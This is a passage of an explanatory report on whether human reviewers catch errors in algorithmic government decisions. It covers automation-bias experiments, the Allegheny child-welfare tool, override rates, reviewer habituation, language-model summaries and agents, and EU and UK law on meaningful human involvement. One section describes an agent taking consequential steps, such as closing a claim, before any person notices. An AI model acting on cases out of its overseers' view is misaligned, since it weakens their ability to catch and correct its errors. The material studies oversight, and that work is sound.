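In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran a much larger experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Their task resembles that of an official who ranks people with a computer's help, although the setting was not government.

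The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well. Some chose without help, while others got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told those who got the generic advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

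Despite this warning, professionals followed the generic AI as readily as others followed the fair one. Neither group followed the advice closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the advice still changed the overall pattern. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

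People can reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its discrimination, because a slight influence in the same direction adds up over thousands of choices. Nobody could detect this from a single pair of applicants, because the man may simply have been the better one.

Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, so their departures from its advice made their choices less accurate on average. But some departures from the generic AI's advice must have made the choices fairer. Whether these count as catches or false changes depends on the organisation's goal, which someone has to settle before measuring the reviewers. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the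 two conflicted.

### Child-welfare workers and faulty scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues found more encouraging evidence in a real government office. Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 using administrative records about the family. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

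A fault caused some database queries to return zero, so parts of a family's history dropped out of the calculation. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. After excluding cases where workers had no choice, they studied 11,802 reports.

The tool influenced the workers. Before its launch, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards 71%. But they did not always follow it, and did so less often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory on their screens, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

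The hotline workers did better when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the hotline workers had recognised real need.

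The protection was weaker for families whose risk the tool overestimated. Workers still investigated more than half of those it had wrongly labelled mandatory, and for scores below the top range they corrected overestimates much less clearly than underestimates. They may have considered an unnecessary visit a smaller mistake than leaving a child in danger. Investigating these families was not necessarily wrong, because the score is only one of the things a worker should consider.

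Like the Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefits, these workers did not know why a case had a high score. But they had heard the caller's account and could look up the original records, so they could form their own view of the family. They had also done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this information and experience probably helped, and ask whether workers hired later would do as well.

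The fault was also relatively easy to catch, because the software had lost information that workers could see for themselves. A model may go wrong even when all its inputs are correct, for instance by overrating the risk for poor families because they appear more often in public records. The study does not show that workers could detect that kind of error. Its data end in December 2017, and the tool produced a number rather than a persuasive written assessment.

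### Experts who barely use the score

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle, when many applicants no longer submitted test scores. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate overall but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, they chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw.

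Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score, even when the two models disagreed substantially. This is reassuring for applicants whose officers saw the harsher score. But it doesn't show that officers caught mistakes, because admissions decisions have no single correct answer and the study did not try to establish one. Officers who ignored every score would also avoid being misled by bad ones, but they would get no help from good ones. The university used the scores only as a rough guide, and no threshold advanced or rejected anyone, so the effects might be much stronger in a benefits office that makes the software's result the default.

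Lee and colleagues' review of other field research shows that results depend heavily on the officials. According to one study of the Allegheny tool, workers reduced the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges overrode a recommended bail default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Virginia judges gave shorter sentences to people with lower risk scores, but they were lenient towards young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. In a separate experiment on human monitoring, people were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

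### What an override rate can show

Agencies can easily count how often officials replace a system's result, but they cannot tell from this *override rate* whether officials replaced the right ones. The official in the opening example changed 340 of 10,000 results, or 3.4%, and left 540 errors. A colleague who also changed 340 results, but only incorrect ones, would leave 160 errors.

An override rate close to zero could mean that the system is very accurate, that nobody is reading the files, or that officials are afraid to disagree. In Poland's employment service, some managers discouraged or banned overrides, so a low rate there would have reflected the managers' instructions as much as the quality of the algorithm. Australia's aged-care assessors are not allowed to override the home-care level the system assigns.

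A high override rate does not show that officials catch a system's mistakes either. Allegheny's workers overrode about a third of the "mandatory" labels, apparently with some skill. But Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites evidence that American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and that this inflates detention rates. A target for how often officials disagree with a system could easily produce more overrides like the judges'.

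To learn more, an agency would have to take random samples of both the results officials accepted and those they changed, and have someone investigate each case from scratch. In the opening example, this check would show that officials missed errors in about 3.6% of the results they accepted and that about 56% of their changes were mistakes. The agency should also compare the figures for different groups, since the Kentucky problem would not appear in an average.

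In some services, even this check is incomplete. Allegheny County learned what social workers found when they visited a family, but it had no such evidence about the families it decided not to visit.

### How reviewers change with practice

An official may use the same tool for years, and may not keep catching its mistakes at the same rate as in the first week. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use of a tool.

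They propose measuring several effects separately. Suppose that at the end of a year, officials who have never used a tool decide 80% of cases correctly, first-time users decide 84% correctly, and those who have used it all year decide 78% correctly. The *immediate effect* is a gain of 4 percentage points, and the *habituation effect* is a loss of 6. The overall effect is the sum of the two, a loss of 2 points, but an agency that tested the tool only on new users would have seen a gain and adopted it.

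The *skilling effect* is the difference in performance between people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it. If officials who had used the tool all year got 74% of cases right on the day it broke down, they would be 6 percentage points less accurate than colleagues who had always worked without it. This is relevant to De-Arteaga and colleagues' question about new staff, because an official who has never decided a case alone may lack the independent judgement needed to challenge a score.

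To measure these effects, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign some officials to use the tool throughout the trial, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. In a simpler trial, each official sees the tool for some cases and not for others. This design can mismeasure the effects because habits that officials form with the tool carry over to cases without it.

### Summaries, drafts and agents

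An official reviewing a score can compare it with the file, but one who reads a summary instead of the file has much less to compare it with. If a language model wrongly states that a claimant with a spinal injury can lift 20 kilograms, an examiner may find this odd and look it up. But the examiner has no such reason to look for a surgeon's note that the model left out, so examiners could miss nearly all omissions.

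Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, point out that language-model agents compiling evidence make many small discretionary decisions about what to include and how to present it. An official who uses such an agent therefore hands over part of the judgement, even while keeping the formal decision. Baum and Laux distinguish an overseer who forms a view independently of the system from one whose view consists partly of what the system has presented. An official who knows a case only through the system's summary is close to the second kind, and so is poorly placed to catch the system's mistakes.

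Links from each statement to the page it came from would help an examiner check what is in the summary, but not what is missing. To find omissions, someone has to read complete files, and a small sample may wrongly suggest that there are none. If the model leaves out a decisive fact in 2% of cases, a check of 50 files has a 36% chance of finding no omissions. With 200 files, the chance falls below 2%. One person reading at ten seconds a page would need about fifteen weeks to get through 200 files of 1,000 pages each. A large agency could do this a few times a year, but not for every claim.

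Published tests of language models provide little of the evidence an agency needs. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 1,304 papers on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) for language-model agents. They looked for realistic public-sector tasks that form part of a larger process, and for results that cover cost and fairness as well as success. No benchmark met all their criteria. Even one that did would mainly measure what the agent can do by itself, and an agency also needs to know whether its officials would notice the agent's failures.

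The timing of a review matters more when an agent can act as well as write. Rystrøm and colleagues note that an agent can take several consequential actions before a person notices. For example, an agent might email a claimant for a payslip, record that no reply came and close the claim. An official who reads the log a week later can see that each step followed the rules, but may not see that the email went to an old address. The agency could let the agent send reminders on its own but require an official to contact the claimant before the agent closes a claim.

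Reading such logs can also be dull. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more interesting, and the tutors liked being able to share examples with each other, but they still doubted whether their work mattered.

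The tutors had some reason to feel this way, since the lecturer held back their feedback and used it to update the assistant only once. The study was very small and looked at how the job felt, not how many errors people missed. But a caseworker whose corrections go into a database with no visible result would probably feel much the same, and a better interface wouldn't fix that.

### Ways to improve a review

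The effects of training seem limited. Green cites research showing that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify a system's output. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington experiment in which people chose job applicants with help from biased AI. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal their own unconscious associations. That is a useful improvement for a short exercise, but most of the bias remained, and an employee might not remember the lesson a year later.

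Changing what officials see on the screen can help them catch mistakes or make them miss more. Green cites experiments in which explanations of a recommendation led people to trust wrong recommendations more. A more promising approach is to have officials record a provisional decision before they see the system's. This gives them something to compare it with, and would also let the agency see how often the advice changes their minds. However, it takes longer, because officials must work through the case before getting any help.

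Designers can also remove options that the system rates as unsafe. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone and choose how to handle ten emergencies. Depending on the group, the software left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Accuracy improved measurably only when a single option remained, and the people in that group felt less responsible when the drone crashed. The volunteers were not drone pilots and nobody was in danger. But an official who can only press "accept" has even less reason to feel responsible, because a government system may be wrong more often than the software in the experiment, which was right in nearly every round.

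More time per case should raise the catch rate. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance, though without a figure for how many files a day are too many. An agency can free up time by reviewing fewer cases. Suppose it can identify 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions as especially error-prone, and these contain 200 of the 500 errors. At the same rates, the official from the opening example would fix 60 errors and add 16, leaving 456 in total, compared with 540 after reviewing all 10,000. With more time for each file, the official might do better still. But nobody would review the other 300 errors, so the people affected by them would depend on appeals and random checks.

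An agency can measure its reviewers' accuracy by planting test files with known answers among the real ones. If a team catches 30 of 100 planted errors, its true catch rate is probably between about 20% and 40%. The agency also has to plant correct files, and more of them, because reviewers who wrongly change 2% of correct files would make only about two such mistakes in 100, too few to estimate the rate well. Without correct files, reviewers would soon learn that they score better by being more suspicious. The planted errors need to resemble the system's actual ones, and staff must remove the test files before they trigger a payment or a letter. Testing alone only measures reviewers' performance, but prompt feedback on the results might also improve it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly recommends giving decision-makers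 data on their own performance and possible biases.

Adding a second reviewer can help or hurt, depending on the rule for combining the two opinions. The figures below again assume 500 errors in 10,000 decisions, and reviewers who each independently catch 30% of errors and wrongly change 2% of correct results.

| Rule | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 150 | 190 | 540 |
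| Either of two can change a result | 255 | 376 | 621 |
| Both must agree to change it | 45 | 4 | 459 |

Requiring agreement works best here because two people rarely make the same false change. It also adds fairly little work, since the second reviewer reads only the 340 cases that the first wants to change. But it leaves 105 people with wrong results that a single reviewer would have corrected. A second reviewer who reads the first one's reasons might approve more of the good changes, though the two opinions would no longer be independent. Even without seeing those reasons, two people from the same office may miss the same mistakes.

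Allegheny's rule resembles the agreement rule in only one direction. A worker needed a supervisor's agreement to leave a "mandatory" case without an investigation. An agency more worried about wrongful penalties could do the reverse, requiring two officials to impose a penalty but only one to cancel it.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, policies and official documents on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that such rules can do more harm than having none. Green starts from the observation that governments accept an algorithm they would otherwise consider too risky if a person oversees it. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of concerns about the score's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges'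 discretion to deal with them.

Green next argues that people cannot reliably do what these rules expect of them. They struggle to tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice, and they give more weight to whatever it emphasises, often without realising it. Agencies also usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, so checking a prediction can be harder than making one. If this is true, adding a person does not remove the risks that the person was meant to address.

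Oversight rules nevertheless reassure people. Officials can praise an algorithm as objective and, when critics complain, describe it as only a second opinion. Green therefore thinks the rules help agencies introduce systems that would not have survived scrutiny on their own merits.

Human oversight policies also shift blame onto the officials who use a system. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it. The officers could have investigated properly, but they had not chosen the system, which the chief himself had acknowledged was wrong 96% of the time.

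Green also identifies a contradiction in the Wisconsin ruling. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and if the score is supposed to improve sentences, the court needs to know whether it is good enough to change them.

Green's premise about human ability is the most open to dispute. Much of the evidence for it comes from laboratory experiments, often with laypeople. Green acknowledges the Allegheny study as an exception, and the admissions experiment has since shown that trained staff can resist arbitrary differences between scores. But neither study shows that officials reliably find errors, and the bail research suggests they do not. The evidence now supports a narrower premise, that agencies cannot assume their officials will catch mistakes. This is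 enough for most of Green's argument, because the reassurance that officials will catch mistakes is just as false if nobody has checked whether they do.

The table at the start of this section also complicates Green's advice that an agency should fix or abandon an algorithm that needs many overrides. Review helps most when a system is poor, so removing the reviewers then would make the results worse. But in the example with a 10% error rate, review only reduced errors from 1,000 to 880, which supports Green's view that review cannot fix a bad system. An agency should compare how often officials are wrong working alone, how often the software is wrong alone, and how often the two are wrong working together.

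### Institutional oversight

Green's alternative is *institutional oversight*, which would require an agency to justify a high-stakes algorithm before using it. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban police facial recognition, for instance, no matter how accurate it became or how well officers oversaw it.

For other uses, how much people should be involved depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and rigorous tests support the algorithm, software can do most of the work, and too much human involvement might reduce quality. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the remaining cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add an algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

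The agency would then have to show that its proposed form of oversight works. Green suggests experiments with laypeople, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the system. If the oversight worked in both, the agency could adopt the system, but would have to keep monitoring how officials use it, including whether their overrides differ by race. The monitoring would need to last long enough for habits to form, as Wang and Baiocchi's work implies.

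Finally, the agency would publish its justification and could not use the system until the public or an elected body approved it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. The council discusses the departments' reports at a public meeting before it votes. For state and federal agencies, Green proposes a process like the one for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft, invites comments and explains how it has responded to them.

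Green's proposal would put the burden of proof on the people who choose the system, and it would have called into question several of the systems in earlier sections. Australia's health department, for example, would have needed evidence that removing assessors' power to override the system improved funding decisions. But the experiments would cost money and delay useful systems, and the "high-stakes" threshold could let an agency avoid them by describing its system as routine.

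Approval also protects people only if the approving body gets an honest account of what the system does. The proposal for Robodebt went to Cabinet, a more powerful body than a city council, and stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. A council or a public consultation could have been misled in the same way unless someone outside the department could examine the calculation and test it on real cases.

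## When the law counts human involvement as real

Green wants agencies to prove that their reviewers catch mistakes. European data protection law requires less, but it already binds them. It restricts important decisions made without real human involvement, and a token signature does not lift the restriction. Courts and regulators have therefore had to work out what an official must do before a decision no longer counts as fully automated.

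### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping someone's benefit has such an effect. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Government agencies usually have to rely on the second exception, and the law that permits the decision must also contain suitable measures to protect people.

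Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but an agency cannot escape it by having a clerk approve whatever the computer proposes. Under EU guidelines, an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement" (quoted in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, 2025).

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) closed another loophole. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

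The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that the CJEU also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. The lender had the score but not the reasons for it, and SCHUFA had the reasons but would otherwise have had no duty to give them. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the CJEU also read Article 22 as a ban in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it.

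It is less clear how strongly an official must rely on a score before the ruling applies. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court took its account of lenders' behaviour from the German court, and the judges set no percentage. A high rate of agreement between officials and scores may only reflect a good system, so it would be more informative to check whether officials follow the score or the file when the two conflict.

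Many government scores only determine whom an official checks. In advice about tax returns, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that an agency may select cases this way without a specific law. But the agency must first address the risk of discrimination, and a person must meaningfully assess each case before the taxpayer suffers any significant effect. The regulator's later letter to the tax authority, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), explains that a light check or a little extra effort is not normally significant. The effect can quickly become significant if the agency keeps the risk label or shares it for other purposes. The Dutch benefits agency gave its risk scores to a team that screened reports of abuse, so some of those scores might have counted as automated decisions even though an official reviewed every selected application.

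### The right to an explanation

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on how much a person can find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the person could demand an explanation, in terms they could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to get from their data to the result. Telling them how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending them the formula would not. A company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

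If the Dutch benefits agency had told the parent in the earlier example that a shorter distance to the daycare centre would have avoided a review, the parent would have known what to clear up. According to Hogan Lovells, the Dutch regulator similarly sees explanations as a way for people to check the data and challenge the decision.

The right in this ruling applies to people who received a solely automated decision. If an official was meaningfully involved, the person may have to rely on public bodies' ordinary duty to give reasons. But an official who was never told why the software picked a case cannot explain that to the person affected.

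### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Robodebt's software would probably fall outside the Act, which excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people from its definition of AI.

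The Act divides the work between the *provider*, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. An agency that builds its own system is both.

| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Provider | Design the system, including its screens, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| Provider | Build in oversight measures where feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to take |
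| Provider | Enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret results correctly and stay aware of automation bias |
| Provider | Enable overseers to disregard, override or reverse a result, and to stop the system safely |
| Deployer | Give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Deployer | Act on a remote biometric match, such as one from facial recognition, only after two qualified people have separately confirmed it (the law may exempt policing, migration and asylum) |

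Article 26 completes Article 14 by requiring deployers to choose and support overseers. How much a provider has to do depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

Most of these duties concern what an overseer can do. A provider must make it possible to reverse a result, but nobody has to show that overseers reverse the right ones. The deployer's duty to give overseers authority could still matter a great deal. For example, Australia's aged-care software has a working override function, but the rules forbid assessors from using it for ongoing home care. A European agency with similar rules would struggle to show that its overseers had the necessary authority.

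Article 14 also differs from Article 22 in its aim, which is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". One person watching over thousands of automated decisions may therefore be enough to satisfy it, but each of those decisions would still be solely automated under the GDPR and would need a legal exception. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain high-risk decisions, even when an official makes them based on the AI's output.

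These oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless the design changes significantly before then. For the next few years, a European claimant who doubts that anyone read their file will usually have a better argument under the GDPR than under the Act. The Act also requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

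### What European regulators look for

The EDPS says its 2025 paper offers no legal interpretation, but the paper goes further than the legislation in describing good oversight. It calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves decisions, and effective when it has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm. It also adopts Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight.

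The paper recommends giving reviewers enough time for each task and including cases in which the system failed in their training, because seeing failures at first hand can reduce automation bias. It also recommends that outside auditors check how much reviewers depend on the system. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. One way to keep reviewers alert comes from airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them.

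Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which is more directly concerned with the law, consulted on its guidance in March 2025 and published the final version that July. Its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) describes the guidance as a set of examples and questions about people, technology, process and governance. The consultation draft states that it is not a checklist, because what matters depends on the context.

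The draft starts with what a human reviewer can add, such as recognising that a misplaced comma has made an ordinary expense look suspiciously large, or that an address field is empty because the person has a protected address. Reviewers can do this only if they are allowed to look beyond the data the algorithm used and contact the person when necessary. If they have no discretion to decide which information is relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated.

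Reviewers also need a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. If this takes more expertise than one person has, the regulator suggests that people who know the subject work with colleagues who know the system. Reviewers must be free to disagree with the results without being punished for honest mistakes. The handbook for Poland's employment service warned advisers that the system recorded every change they made, and they rarely made any.

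The draft sets no minimum time for a review, because some decisions need more time than others. But it treats daily quotas as a warning sign, along with screens that show a risk score in red or put the label "potential fraudster" before the facts. To check whether reviewers are thinking for themselves, an agency can mix in randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not select, or have reviewers decide some cases without it. It can also plant misleading results and count how often reviewers override the algorithm. The regulator warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm, as the Polish case suggests.

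In August 2025 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applied these ideas to the Dutch tax authority, which was using more than 100 selection tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. The tax authority reported human involvement for over three-quarters of them and none for almost 15%. It did not know whether humans were involved in the rest. The regulator did not accept the first figure as proof that the involvement was meaningful, and asked for a plan to examine every tool.

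Its letter reduces the guidance to three requirements. The official must have all the relevant data and be able to consider individual circumstances. They must be competent to take the decision and understand broadly how the tool works. They must also be able to overrule the tool, and do so when necessary. Time pressure or a confusing system can prevent this, and the decision may then be solely automated in law even though an official took it. The letter adds that a solely automated decision remains so in law if an official steps in only afterwards.

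### The UK's new rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 later replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C requires an organisation to tell people about a significant automated decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation when involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful.

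The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Software can now make many decisions that previously needed a specific exception. Decisions about disability benefits remain harder to automate because they depend on health data. An agency would usually need a law that requires or authorises the automated decision, and would also have to meet a condition of substantial public interest.

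On 31 March 2026 the regulator published a draft interpretation, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). For involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
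- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A person should review every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody has reviewed the cases outside the sample. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record what the person did. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement.

The British draft is stricter in its criteria than in its examples. Its example of meaningful involvement is an HR manager who reviews data from a clocking-in system before warning an employee for lateness. It doesn't mention whether the manager asked why the employee was late. In a similar example in the Dutch draft, the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. The British manager might have missed such a reason and still counted as meaningfully involved.

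The ICO's definition of a decision also excludes cases where a system merely applies a simple rule set by a person, such as a list of payment cards that a shop accepts. An agency could argue that this exclusion covers Robodebt's averaging or a fixed formula for care funding. That would be a broad reading of "simple", since both calculations evaluate information about a person and determine what they owe or receive. But the draft's example of an automated benefit decision does not settle the point, because it involves profiling.

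The consultation closed on 29 May, and Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the final guidance was expected in the summer, but the ICO does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice, which the guidance will inform (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). Its draft impact assessment cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so they need the clarification. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the wider legal landscape "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

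### The duty to inquire

The safeguards in Article 22C do not apply once a person is meaningfully involved, however much the software influenced that person. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that a 1970s rule of British public law can fill part of this gap.

The rule comes from a dispute about schools. Tameside council, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools, but a newly elected council decided to keep them. That left little time to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to go ahead with the original plan. In the House of Lords, then the highest court, Lord Diplock examined whether the education secretary had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer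 it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not properly informed himself, because he had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Both parts of this test are relevant to an official who signs what a system recommends. If the law allows a benefit to stop only when someone's circumstances have changed, an official who checks whether the risk score is above 0.8 has asked the wrong question. To answer the right one, the official needs information about the claimant, and Huq argues that they may also need to know about the system, including whether it suits the task and how reliable it is. The more an authority relies on the recommendation, the more it should find out. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain where its key inputs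 came from or how good they were.

This duty has an advantage over tests that focus on the reviewer, because individual caseworkers would not have to investigate the algorithm while handling cases. Huq places the duty on the public authority, so an agency could test the system once, tell all its officials what it found, and repeat the test when the system changes.

But the courts apply the duty leniently. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court explained that deciding what to investigate is mainly up to the authority. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The Court of Appeal added in 2019 that good information matters more when the authority has wider discretion.

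Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks it can be, because evidence of a system's reliability may become so central that deciding without it would be irrational. Huq seems right about an agency that has never tested its system. But an agency with a weak test report from the supplier would be much harder to challenge, since a court might well accept that a reasonable authority could have relied on the report.

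### One official, 200 recommendations a day

Suppose Marta approves or rejects a computer system's recommendations about housing benefit. She handles 200 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which gives her an average of 2 minutes and 15 seconds for each. In 160 of them the system recommends no change, and in 40 it recommends cutting or stopping the benefit. She sees a summary and can open the full file. To reject a recommendation, she has to write a report that takes 20 minutes. On a typical day she rejects two of the 40 cuts and approves everything else.

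| Test | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling | Solely automated, so unlawful unless a law permits it with suitable protections |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Possibly compliant, if she has the training, support and authority to override |
| EDPS paper | Unknown until someone measures whether she improves the decisions |
| Dutch guidance | Not meaningful in most cases, because she lacks the time to consider individual circumstances |
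| ICO draft | Not meaningful in cases where she only glances at the summary, so the Article 22C safeguards apply |
| Duty to inquire, as Huq reads it | Depends on what the agency knows about the claimant and the system |

Marta approves 95% of the cuts, but that rate alone would not determine whether her involvement is real under any of these tests. The 20-minute report she must write for each rejection is stronger evidence. If she rejected ten cuts instead of two, the reports would take 200 minutes and leave her 79 seconds for each of the other cases. She has the authority to disagree, but using it takes time away from other people's cases, so both the Dutch and British regulators would have good reason to doubt that her authority is real.

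They would also agree that Marta's signature alone does not prove real human involvement, and that she must be able to change the result before it takes effect, have the relevant facts and understand to some degree how the system works. Nobody sets a minimum review time, though it is hard to see how she could consider a family's circumstances in two minutes.

The tests give different results if the agency tries to improve its review by having Marta concentrate on some of the files. Suppose she studies 20 files for 20 minutes each and signs the other 180 in the remaining 50 minutes, about 17 seconds each. Under the ICO's draft, those 180 decisions are solely automated, because careful work on one file does not count towards another. Under Article 14, this might be a sensible way to supervise the system, especially if the 20 files are the riskiest. Under the duty to inquire, the 180 decisions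 could be defensible if the agency had strong evidence that the system is reliable in simple cases.

Under this arrangement in the UK, the 180 people whose files Marta barely saw gain the right to make representations and obtain human intervention under Article 22C. The 20 whose files she studied do not, although they may have other rights of appeal. This makes some sense, because a person has already considered their cases. But if Marta read their files carefully and was still misled by the system, they have lost a safeguard that would have helped them.

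Claimants will rarely know which group they are in, because a letter with Marta's name on it looks the same whether she spent 20 minutes or 17 seconds on the case. The record the ICO wants organisations to keep could therefore be a claimant's best evidence, provided it shows which documents she opened and for how long.

The EDPS differs from the others in judging involvement partly by its results. If Marta had ample time and authority but added more errors than she fixed, like the official in the previous section's opening example, she would probably meet all five of the ICO's criteria. Her involvement would still not be meaningful under the EDPS's definition, because it made the decisions worse. Whether human involvement improves decisions matters more for the people affected, but it is much harder to establish in a dispute about a single case. That may be why the legal tests focus on what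 the reviewer could see and do.

### Delay and token reviewers

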